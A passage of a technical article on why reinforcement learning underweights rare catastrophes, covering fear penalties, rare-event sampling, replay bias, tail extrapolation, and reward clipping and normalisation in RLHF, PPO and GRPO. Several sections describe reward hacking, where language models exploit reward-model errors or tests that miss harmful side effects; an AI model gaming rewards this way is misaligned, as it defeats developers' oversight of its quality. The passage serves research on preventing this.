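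Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent stores the last few states before it in a danger memory, which it never empties. Earlier states go into a safe memory, and the fear network trains on equal numbers from each. The critic's value target then becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

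where F(s′) is the predicted probability of catastrophe and the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty.

On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a fear radius of 20 worked much better than a short one. With the short radius, the fear network sometimes predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Replaying the catastrophes more often did not by itself improve on DQN. On Atari, where Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher in all three games they tried, but in Seaquest it died about as often as before.

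A penalty for fear could make an agent too cautious. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward it can lose this way when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the agent's average reward per step is at most λε below the best, where λ is the fear factor. With ε = 0.01 and the fear factor of 0.5 they used on Atari, the loss is at most 0.005. With the factor of 40 they used on the hill, the limit is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when rewards can't exceed 1.

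Intrinsic fear can keep an agent off the bridge. Suppose half of the states in the safe memory, and all of those in the danger memory, come from crossings. Two out of three crossings in the fear network's training data are then labelled dangerous, so the network learns a score of about 0.67 for a risk of 0.001. With a fear factor of 1, even an agent with clipped rewards values the bridge at about 0.33 and takes the detour. But it would do the same if the bridge failed once in a million crossings, or if a fall lost the agent only 2 points. The method protects an agent from forgetting a disaster it has already had, provided that someone can recognise catastrophes and the best policy has little reason to go near them. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) continues work on the idea, drawing on the biology of fear.

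### Making disasters more common in a simulator

A simulator can produce as many falls as the designer wants. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, raise the probability of a rare event from its true value ε to a higher value ε̂, and then correct for the change with importance sampling. The critic multiplies each value target by a weight, which is

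ε/ε̂ after a rare event

(1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) otherwise

Suppose the simulator makes half of all crossings end in a fall. Each fall gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so its reward of −1,000 counts as −2. Each safe crossing gets a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998, so its reward of 1 counts as 1.998. The average is still (−2 + 1.998)/2 = −0.001, but the targets for falls and safe crossings now differ by about 4 instead of 1,001.

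| Falls in the simulator | Weighted fall | Weighted safe crossing | Standard deviation | Crossings for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (true rate) | −1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 4,000 |
| 1% | −100 | 1.01 | 10.0 | 400 |
| 10% | −10 | 1.11 | 3.3 | 44 |
| 50% | −2 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 90% | −1.1 | 9.99 | 3.3 | 44 |

The best rate of falls equals their share of the total value, ignoring signs. On the bridge, falls contribute 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and safe crossings contribute 0.999, so the best rate is just over one half. Frank and colleagues' algorithm estimates these contributions during training and adjusts the rate in each state.

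Oversampling also removes much of the reason for clipping. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weighted fall moves an estimate near zero by about 0.2, whereas an unweighted fall would move it by 100. A Huber loss with a threshold of 2 would still learn the mean. But if the designer clips rewards to ±1 before applying the weights, a fall counts as −0.002 and the bridge's estimated value is 0.998 again.

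Frank and colleagues tested the method on small random environments in which one state had a 0.001 chance of occurring and a reward of about 10,000. Ordinary TD learning was less accurate than their method, even when it took 2,300 real steps for each step of theirs, enough for a 90 per cent chance of seeing the event. In a larger test, the critic evaluated a plan for a telecommunications network between ten cities, where each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm raised the failure rate to about once every 54 days and settled quickly on a stable value, while ordinary TD learning took much longer to reach the same value. The policy was fixed in both tests. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights in Q-learning, so that an agent can choose actions in a computer network where servers may fail.

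The designer has to know the true probability of the event. On the bridge, the value of crossing is 1 − 1,001ε, so the detour is better only if ε exceeds about 0.0005. A designer who underestimates the risk by a little more than half gets a precise estimate that ranks the wrong route higher. Frank and colleagues also assume that rare events happen whatever action the agent takes. That assumption holds for a rope that snaps by itself, but not for an accident caused by careless steering.

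### Replaying surprising experiences

Without a simulator, an agent can at least make more use of the falls in its memory. In prioritised replay, which Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, added to DQN, the probability of replaying a stored step depends on the size of its TD error δ:

P(i) = |δᵢ|^α / (sum of |δ|^α over the memory)

When α = 0, every stored step is equally likely to be sampled, and when α = 1, a step with twice the error is twice as likely to be sampled. Sampling by error changes the mix of outcomes the critic trains on, so Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by a weight, (1/(N × P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored steps and P(i) is the probability of sampling step i. Setting β = 1 fully corrects for the change. In their main version, they raise β from 0.4 to 1 by the end of training because, they argue, a small bias matters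 little while the policy and the value targets are still changing.

How large is the bias before then? Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, show that squared error combined with prioritised replay has the same average effect as uniform replay with a loss of

|δ|^(2 + α − αβ)

With full correction, the exponent is 2 and the critic learns the mean. With Schaul and colleagues' starting values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 2.36. Large errors then count for more than under squared error, and the bridge's value settles at −5.2 instead of its true mean of −0.001. The agent makes the right choice here, but it would also avoid a bridge where a fall lost only 100 points, because the critic would value that bridge at 0.37 when its true mean is 0.899.

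Incomplete correction therefore exaggerates a rare disaster. Fully proportional replay with absolute error avoids this, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that it gives the least noisy updates of any pairing of replay scheme and loss whose average update matches that of squared error. When the estimate equals the true mean, half of the replayed crossings are falls, which was also the best share in the simulator.

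In their Atari experiments, Schaul and colleagues still clipped rewards and TD errors to between −1 and 1, so a fall from the bridge would get no more priority than many ordinary setbacks. Prioritised replay also can't replay falls that never happened, and if the memory happens to contain too few, even the fully corrected average is wrong. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the method's formulas to train language models.

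### Extrapolating from milder losses

Insurers and engineers often need to estimate losses or floods larger than any on record. Extreme value theory lets them do this from the large but less extreme cases. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale σ and shape ξ. If ξ is 0, the tail thins out exponentially. Larger values mean heavier tails, and at ξ = 1 or above the average loss is infinite.

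Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use the theory to estimate CVaR. Suppose an agent has run 1,000 episodes and the designer wants the average loss in the worst 0.1 per cent, which is a single episode. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u. Here u is a loss of 10, which 100 of the episodes exceed.
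2. Subtract u from those 100 losses. Suppose the excesses have a mean of 5 and a variance of 50.
3. Fit the distribution. Matching the mean and variance gives ξ = ½(1 − 5²/50) = 0.25 and σ = 5 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.75.
4. Extrapolate with the formula

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

Here s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by the share in the target tail, or 0.1/0.001 = 100. The estimated loss is about 58. This estimate uses 100 episodes instead of one, so it varies less from batch to batch. The Pareto distribution may fit badly if the threshold is too low, and too few losses remain for the fit if it is too high.

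Davar and colleagues first tested the extrapolated CVaR estimate on a policy with one adjustable number. With 2,000 samples per update and a target of the worst 0.2 per cent, the usual CVaR estimate depends on only four losses. The extrapolated estimate approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. In a second test, a bank that had sold a stock option had to decide how much of the risk to offset by buying other options. Extrapolation helped more with 1,000 simulated price paths than with 10,000. The method changed each policy setting separately and repeated the estimate each time, so it was impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights.

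Pérez Mendoza and Godin removed that obstacle. Once the threshold is fixed, every later step is a smooth formula, so standard software can calculate how each network weight affects the estimated CVaR. In each round of training, their method tests whether any of 20 thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles of the losses gives a good fit. If none does, it uses the empirical CVaR, which is the average of the worst losses in the sample.

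The first test of the method used losses drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution, where the best values of the two policy settings were 2 and −1. Training reached 1.99 and −0.99 after 100 updates. The empirical CVaR followed a similar path, so the test shows that the method works but not that it has an advantage.

The main test was another hedging problem. A bank has sold an option to buy a stock at 140 when the stock costs 100, and a neural network adjusts the bank's holding every trading day for three months. Occasionally the price jumps, typically by about half. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one network with each of the two estimates of the average loss in the worst 0.1 per cent of cases, and tested both networks on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths chosen because the option's payoff was in its top 0.1 per cent. A positive hedging error is a loss to the bank.

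| Hedging error | Ordinary paths, empirical | Ordinary paths, extrapolated | Extreme paths, empirical | Extreme paths, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The networks were almost equally good on ordinary paths, but extrapolation cut the average loss on extreme paths by 43 per cent. This advantage appeared whether the networks trained on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 paths, and more data did not clearly improve either network. In separate training runs, extrapolation lowered the CVaR on validation paths faster for about the first 15 passes through the data, and its four runs differed less from one another. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaR.

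The large gain on extreme paths therefore came without a clear gain in the measure that both networks were trained to improve. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the gain on extreme paths as an equal reduction in overall risk. Only one path in a thousand is extreme, so reducing the loss on each by 7.46 lowers the overall average loss by less than 0.01.

Their fitting method also requires a finite variance, which means a shape below ½, and the code caps estimates just below that value. Davar and colleagues saw the biggest benefit at a shape of 0.8. In the worked example, with the same average excess, a shape of 0.8 would put the extrapolated loss 2.6 times as far above the threshold as a shape of ½ does. The proof that the estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes that the excesses follow the Pareto distribution exactly, which passing a test of fit doesn't establish.

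Extrapolation fails when the disaster has a different cause from the milder losses. Suppose one crossing in ten ends with a bruise, and the losses from bruises are exponentially distributed with an average of 5. Before the agent's first fall, the formula puts the average of the worst thousandth of losses at 28. Even with the heaviest tail that the code allows, the estimate would be only 95. The true figure is 1,000, because falls happen when the rope snaps, and data on bruises contain no information about that. The hedging experiment tests how well the method uses rare losses that are already in the data, since about 2.5 per cent of paths contain a jump and even the smallest training set had more than a thousand such paths. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same theorem about the tail, so its method also depends on a link between large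 losses and larger ones.

### Estimating how often a trained agent fails

Testing after training has the same shortage of disasters. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the bridge is better than the detour, a tester would need about 6,000 crossings without a fall. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. Random testing would then take at least 100 million miles.

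Uesato and colleagues propose testing the agent where it is most likely to fail. They train a network to predict failure from the starting conditions. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough data, so they use data from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. To find a failure, they draw many random starting conditions and run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk.

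In one test, a simulated humanoid had to stay on its feet. A typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes after training for only about 300,000. Random testing for 300,000 episodes would have a 7 per cent chance of finding no fall. For the median agent, the guided search needed 33 episodes on average to find one. In a driving simulator, it found a failure in 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training was often an easy way to improve on random testing, but one humanoid had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others.

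Uesato and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how common failures are, which a search for failures doesn't reveal. Suppose falls from the bridge happen only in high wind, which blows on 1 per cent of days and makes one crossing in ten fatal. A tester who crosses only on windy days needs 44 crossings for a 99 per cent chance of a fall, and multiplies the observed rate by 0.01 to get the overall rate. But this tester would miss any falls that happen on calm days. The method therefore gives every starting condition some chance of being tested, in proportion to the square root of its predicted risk. It estimated the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, in 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

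The reduction in testing depends on the final agent failing in ways that resemble the earlier versions' failures. If the predictor scores a dangerous situation too low, the tester will rarely try it and will often report too low a failure rate. Running random tests alongside the guided ones offers some protection and at most doubles the amount of testing. An estimate within a factor of three of the true rate is also too imprecise for some decisions. If the tester estimated a fall rate of 0.00033 when the true rate was 0.001, the bridge would appear to be worth 0.67, and the tester would approve it.

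Later methods also steer what happens during an episode. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the probability of failure as a value that a critic can learn, with a reward of 1 for reaching a failure and 0 for any other ending. On the bridge with the fraying rope, the value of each state is the chance that a run starting there ends in a fall. A tester can use these values to decide which chance events to make more common. If each of the three steps towards a fall happens half the time instead of one time in ten, one run in eight ends in a fall. Weighting each fall by (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008 recovers the true rate, 0.125 × 0.008 = 0.001.

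In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) train networks to choose sampling probabilities for each state in long tasks. They combine several sampling policies because a single policy may concentrate on one kind of failure and miss the others.

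## Clipped and normalised rewards in language model training

In RLHF, a reward model takes a prompt and a language model's answer and returns a single score. Training programs usually limit or rescale this score several times before using it to update the language model's weights. Any of these steps can make a disastrous answer count no more than a slightly poor one, even when the reward model gave the two very different scores.

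### From a score to an update

Suppose an answer gets a score of −10 at a point in training when recent scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A program that uses PPO may then do the following:

1. It whitens the score, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The −10 becomes −5. It may then clip the result. With limits of ±0.3, the −5 becomes −0.3.
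2. It assigns this reward to the answer's last token (a token is a word or part of a word). At every token, it also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.
3. It uses the critic's estimates to turn these rewards into an advantage for each token. It then whitens the advantages within the batch and sometimes clips them.
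4. It updates the policy, and PPO's clip on probability ratios limits how far the policy moves.
5. It updates the critic, often with a limit on how far each estimate can move per batch.
6. In both updates, it also clips the gradient.

Whitening the advantages limits the effect of a bad answer even if its score was not clipped. If a share p of the tokens in a batch have the same low advantage and all the others have the same higher one, whitening turns the low advantage into −√((1 − p)/p). For one bad answer among 32 of equal length, the result is −√31, or about −5.6, whether the score was −10 or −1,000.

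The limit in step 5 is known as value clipping. If G is the critic's target and V_old its estimate before the batch, the loss is

max((V − G)², (clip(V, V_old − δ, V_old + δ) − G)²)

Suppose V_old is 0, δ is 0.2 and the target is −10. The loss falls as V moves down to −0.2 and is flat below that, so this target can't lower the estimate further until the next batch. A target of −1 would give the same limit. If the critic learns fast enough to reach the limit, a rare batch with a terrible score lowers the estimate by no more than an ordinary batch can raise it.

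### Reward clipping in 2023

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared many of these limits in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, mostly on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. When they trained it with plain PPO, the scores kept rising, but evaluations by people and GPT-4 showed no improvement in the answers. The answers also grew longer, and the distribution of scores developed a long tail.

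Whitening and clipping the scores made training more stable. One of the limits tested was ±0.3. If the whitened scores follow a normal distribution, this limit clips about three quarters of them, so a mildly disappointing answer gets the same score as the worst one in the batch. Even this tight limit seemed only to delay the collapse. Looser limits led to higher scores later in training, but not to better answers in manual evaluation.

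Zheng and colleagues therefore recommended a loose clip together with a KL penalty, which did more to keep long runs stable. Clipping the advantages tightly had much the same effect as clipping the scores, but the limit was harder to tune. Combining advantage clipping with value clipping caused conflicts. Dividing the scores by a running standard deviation without clipping them made no clear difference, as one would expect if the program whitens the advantages later, because whitening cancels any constant factor.

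The PPO-max training recipe normalises and clips the reward scores, adds a KL penalty, and clips both the value loss and the gradients. On English prompts that test for harmful answers, human annotators preferred the PPO-max model's answer 62 per cent of the time and the original model's 5 per cent. Training on clipped scores can therefore make a model much less harmful on ordinary tests. But the annotators recorded only which answer was better, not by how much, so these results can't show whether clipping made the model worse at avoiding the worst outcomes.

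### Why designers cap high scores

During training, the policy exploits only the reward model errors that make a score too high. When a bad answer gets a high score, the policy learns to produce more answers like it, whereas it just learns to avoid a good answer that gets a low score.

The reward models Zheng and colleagues trained made both kinds of error. Some gave high scores to long answers with invented facts, and low scores to honest answers that admitted they lacked information. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what a policy learns from such errors. One model, asked for presentation slides on computer chips in aerospace, strung together technical and aerospace terms with almost no meaning. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean holiday with that of a trip to Las Vegas, wrote at length about beaches and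 gave no prices.

Fu and colleagues also checked how well scores matched quality at different levels. A reward model's scores imply a probability that one answer beats another:

σ(r − r′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r and r′ are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function. Early in training, the predicted chance of beating the starting model's answer matched the verdicts of a separate judge. They stopped matching once the prediction passed about 0.8, equivalent to a lead of only 1.4 points.

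*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, can fail to prevent this when the errors in the scores are heavy-tailed. The paper treats each score as the sum of the answer's true quality and an error. A policy can then copy the starting model almost all the time, occasionally produce an answer with an enormous error, and earn an average score as high as you like with almost no KL penalty.

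For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². In the starting model, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a million. A policy that raises this to 1 per cent adds at least 10 points to its average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers also adds at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the error had a light tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), adding 10 points by making errors above t more likely would require a divergence of about 10 however large t was.

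The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Ordinary training could learn one only by sampling some of its extreme-scoring answers, which developers could then notice. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty leads to better and better answers when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that errors are independent in practice.

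They also tested two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one for 1 per cent of answers would have added only about 0.03 to the average score, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They tested random text, the output of an ordinary chat model and the results of this search, whereas Zheng and colleagues saw the long tail in a policy that had already trained too long against its reward model.

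Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. An upper bound is enough, because the policy gains from errors that make the score too high. With a ceiling of 5 and a typical score of 0, using the strange answers 1 per cent of the time adds at most 0.05 to the average score. The bound must apply to each score, because if the designer instead applies a bounded function to the average, the best policies are again no better than the starting model.

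Another option is to change the penalty. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post about the same research, points to a 2025 proof by Cassidy Laidlaw that a limit on the chi-squared divergence works where a limit on KL doesn't. The chi-squared divergence squares the ratio between the new and old probabilities, so the penalty is large when a policy makes very rare answers much more likely. In the example above, the divergence is about 100 for both policies, so moving to rarer and larger errors no longer reduces the penalty for gaining the 10 points.

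### Testing caps with PPO

In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They trained it to imitate good answers, and then trained a reward model that picked the better answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. They then ran PPO on about 33,000 examples, once for each way of treating the reward model's scores. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the resulting answers with those of the model before PPO. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length, and 50 per cent means no change.

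| Treatment of the scores | Win rate after PPO |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to the running mean ± 1 standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Whiten with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| Rescale by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% |

The program centres a score by subtracting the score of a reference answer generated by the starting model. The version of the log-sigmoid tested here subtracts a higher value, the 85th percentile of such reference scores.

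Symmetric clipping failed completely, probably because its limits moved. As the policy learned to earn higher scores, the running mean rose and the upper limit rose with it, so the policy could always gain by pushing its scores higher. Its answers ended up more than three times as long as the original model's. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped high scores at fixed values, such as 5, and left low scores unchanged. This substantially reduced reward hacking, and lower caps worked better.

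Minimum–maximum rescaling may have done well for a different reason. It is linear and its range moves too, but it divides the scores by a range that can only grow. Dividing the scores by 20 has nearly the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by 20, because the later whitening cancels the overall scale. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The sigmoid shrinks scores as well, so part of its advantage could come from a relatively stronger KL penalty. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

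In a second pass through the data, the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but stayed high with the sigmoid. On Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, PPO with raw scores eventually collapsed, while PPO with the sigmoid remained stable. On Qwen3-4B, neither version collapsed. The sigmoid barely improved a run's best checkpoint, so its main benefit is giving developers more time to stop training before the model gets worse.

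These win rates, like the human comparisons of PPO-max, don't measure how bad a losing answer is, so a method can ignore severity without lowering its win rate.

### What happens to a very bad score

The functions differ most at the low end:

| Centred score | Clip to ±1 | Ceiling of 5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| −3 | −1 | −3 | 0.047 | −3.05 |
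| −10 | −1 | −10 | 0.00005 | −10.00 |
| −1,000 | −1 | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

With the sigmoid, a poor answer at −3 and a disastrous one at −10 differ by less than 0.05, although an answer at 0 is worth at least 0.45 more than either. A policy trained on the sigmoid will even risk a disastrous answer to avoid a poor one. It prefers a 10 per cent chance of 0 and a 90 per cent chance of −10, worth 0.050 on average, to a certain −3, worth 0.047. The log-sigmoid favours the certain −3, which it values at −3.05, over the gamble, which it values at −9.07.

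If we treat the rewards at the river as centred scores, the sigmoid gives the bridge a value of 0.730 and the detour 0.622, so the agent crosses the bridge, however large the penalty for falling. It would take the detour only if it fell on more than about 15 per cent of crossings. The log-sigmoid gives the bridge −1.31 and the detour −0.47, so the agent takes the detour. It would do so if a fall lost more than about 161 points, compared with 499 for an agent that maximises the mean. The log-sigmoid is more cautious because it compresses gains and leaves large losses almost unchanged. A ceiling of 5 changes nothing at the river, so the agent learns the true mean and takes the detour.

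*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposed the log-sigmoid because it emphasises improving poor outputs rather than those that already score well. The paper reports substantial improvements over raw scores in training models to be both helpful and harmless. With two reward models, the function also changes how scores combine. Suppose an answer scores 10 for helpfulness and −10 for harmlessness. Its raw scores add up to 0 and their sigmoids to 1, the same totals as for an answer that scores 0 on both. The log-sigmoids add up to −10 for the first answer and −1.4 for the second, so great helpfulness can't make up for serious harm.

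The ceiling and the log-sigmoid both limit high rewards but not low ones, much like the caps on returns that help agents learn a good CVaR. A score of −1,000 therefore still reaches the critic at full size. Fu and colleagues recommend bounded rewards partly because very large ones make the critic hard to train. That difficulty may have contributed to the log-sigmoid's lower win rate, but the log-sigmoid also used a higher reference score, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lack of a lower limit mattered.

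A low score is also an imperfect measure of harm. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and a centred score of −10 means the answer would almost never be chosen over the reference. An answer can lose every comparison because it is gibberish or because it is dangerous. Leaving scores unclipped preserves the difference between −3 and −10, but that difference reflects how harmful the answers are only if the reward model learned to measure harm.

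### How GRPO treats a lone bad output

Many recent recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of G outputs. The advantage of output i is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Every token in the output gets this advantage. The division removes the size of a lone disaster. Suppose that G − 1 outputs have the same score and one scores d points lower. The bad output is then d(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others is d/G above it. The variance is

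[(d(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(d/G)²] / G = d²(G − 1)/G²

so the standard deviation is d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing by this cancels d:

advantage of the bad output = −√(G − 1)

advantage of each other output = 1/√(G − 1)

With G = 8, the bad output gets a normalised reward of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. If the others scored 1, these values are the same whether the bad output scored 0.99, −2 or −1,000.

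A disaster can also give another bad output a positive advantage. Suppose six outputs score 1, one scores −2 and one scores −1,000. The mean is −124.5, so the output at −2 gets an advantage of 0.37 and training makes it more likely. If the other seven outputs had all scored 1, its advantage would have been −2.65. If all eight outputs are equally disastrous, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

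Suppose four of the eight outputs in each group at the river cross the bridge and four take the detour. In 250 groups there are 1,000 crossings and, on average, one fall. In each of the 249 groups without a fall, the four crossings get an advantage of 1 each, for a total of 996 across those groups. In the group with the fall, the three safe crossings get 0.38 each and the fall gets −2.65, for a total of about −1.5. The policy therefore learns to cross. Raising the penalty for a fall to a million would barely change these advantages.

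Clipping advantages after normalising them may have no effect. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) train a model to reason about images, using groups of eight and clipping the advantages to ±3. Normalisation already keeps every advantage in a group of eight within ±2.65, so this clip never changes anything.

GRPO may also benefit less from a sigmoid, since the division already limits extreme scores. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid made less difference with GRPO than with PPO, and they attribute this to GRPO having no critic that large rewards could destabilise. Reward hacking still occurred in some GRPO runs. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent with raw scores, but ended near 62 per cent with the sigmoid.

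### Dropping or changing the division

Some researchers do not divide by the standard deviation, for reasons unrelated to disasters. If the scores in a group are almost equal, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns small differences into large advantages. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, dropped the division because it amplifies noise in finely graded scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, tested dropping it on mathematics problems. Training without the division was more stable and accurate on easy problems, where nearly all answers soon became correct, but dropping it made little difference on hard ones.

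Subtracting only the mean also restores the size of a disaster. Across the 250 groups at the river, the advantages of the crossings then add up to 1 in each of the 249 safe groups and −499.5 in the group with the fall. The overall total is −250.5, so the policy learns to take the detour. However, the group with the fall produces a far larger gradient than any other, and gradient clipping may shrink it again.

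A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu and colleagues found that this worked better than dividing by each group's own standard deviation. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models to reason in fewer words. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and each group has 16 answers. Because training cuts off long answers, many groups contain only one correct answer, and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that answer a large advantage. The largest advantage was 3.75 with group-level division and 1.88 with batch-level division. Accuracy on one set of competition problems fell below 5 per cent partway through training with group-level division, but stayed above 10 per cent with batch-level division.

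The change affects rare failures and rare successes in the same way. If half of the answers in the batch were correct, it would also cut the advantage of a single wrong answer alongside 15 correct ones from −3.75 to −1.88. With 0/1 rewards, batch-level division therefore reduces how strongly a rare mistake influences the policy's training.

When scores can be very low, batch-level division gives a disaster more weight than group-level division does, but still not its full weight. Liu and colleagues used batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each. At the river, with half of the outputs crossing, about 60 per cent of such batches would contain no fall. These batches have a standard deviation of 0.25, and their crossings have a total advantage of 512. A batch with one fall has a standard deviation of about 31, and the total for its crossings, including the fall, is only about −12. The policy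 therefore still learns to cross. The fall gets an advantage of about −28, compared with −2.65 under group-level division, but a fall a thousand times worse would get about the same. The penalty keeps its full size only if the divisor does not jump whenever a disaster occurs, so the designer would need to divide by a fixed number or an average over many batches.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

Much of the newer training does not use a reward model. Lambert describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the newest type of post-training, the stage that makes a pretrained model useful. A program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, and the usual reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This reward does not measure how severe a failure is. Code that stops with an error message gets 0, and so does code that fails the tests after deleting the user's files.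 If the tests don't check for deleted files, code that deletes them can still pass and get 1.

More detailed rewards do not necessarily change this. *StructReward* is designed to add information to what it describes as a single-bit reward by comparing a model's reasoning steps with a reference solution. But a response gets credit for its steps only if the final answer is correct. A correct answer in the right format can earn from 0.35 to about 1.21, while a wrong answer earns at most 0.10. The extra detail therefore distinguishes among correct answers but leaves nearly all wrong answers with the same reward.

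A designer could account for severity by giving code that deletes files a reward of −1,000 instead of 0. With GRPO's usual normalisation and groups of eight, this would make no difference if the other seven outputs were correct, because the lone failure would get a normalised reward of −2.65 either way.

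## Training language models against rare harmful outputs

Keeping a disaster's score at full size helps only if the model produces the disaster during training. A model with safety training does so only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open chat models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they generated one answer by always picking the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 more at random. They used a judge model to identify the harmful answers.

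| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase could come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of requests. But the judge flagged nothing for 82 per cent of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, which suggests an error rate of at most about one in 50,000 on that model's answers.

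An agent can't cross the bridge without risking a fall, but a language model picks every token itself, so it could drop the harmful answers and keep the good ones. Training on average reward should therefore eventually eliminate the harmful answers, as long as they score badly, but this can take a long time.

### Why standard training stalls

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of an output only when the model samples it. As bad outputs become rarer, fewer updates act against them.

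A model with only two possible outputs shows how severe the slowdown is. Let p be the probability of the bad output, Δ the amount by which its reward falls short of the other's, and η the learning rate. If training adjusts the log-odds of the bad output, each step on the average reward changes p by about

−ηΔp²

when p is small. One factor of p reflects how rarely the model samples the bad output. The other arises because a given change in log-odds moves a small probability less. With ηΔ = 1, it takes about 900 steps to get from one in 100 to one in 1,000, another 9,000 to reach one in 10,000, and another 90,000 to reach one in 100,000. A penalty ten times as large makes every stage ten times faster, but each tenfold reduction still takes ten times as long as the last.

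If every training step included a copy of the bad output to penalize, the output's log-odds would fall by a fixed amount per step and its probability p would shrink exponentially. If the log-odds fell by 0.01 per step, each tenfold reduction in p would take about 230 steps.

### A model that searches for bad outputs

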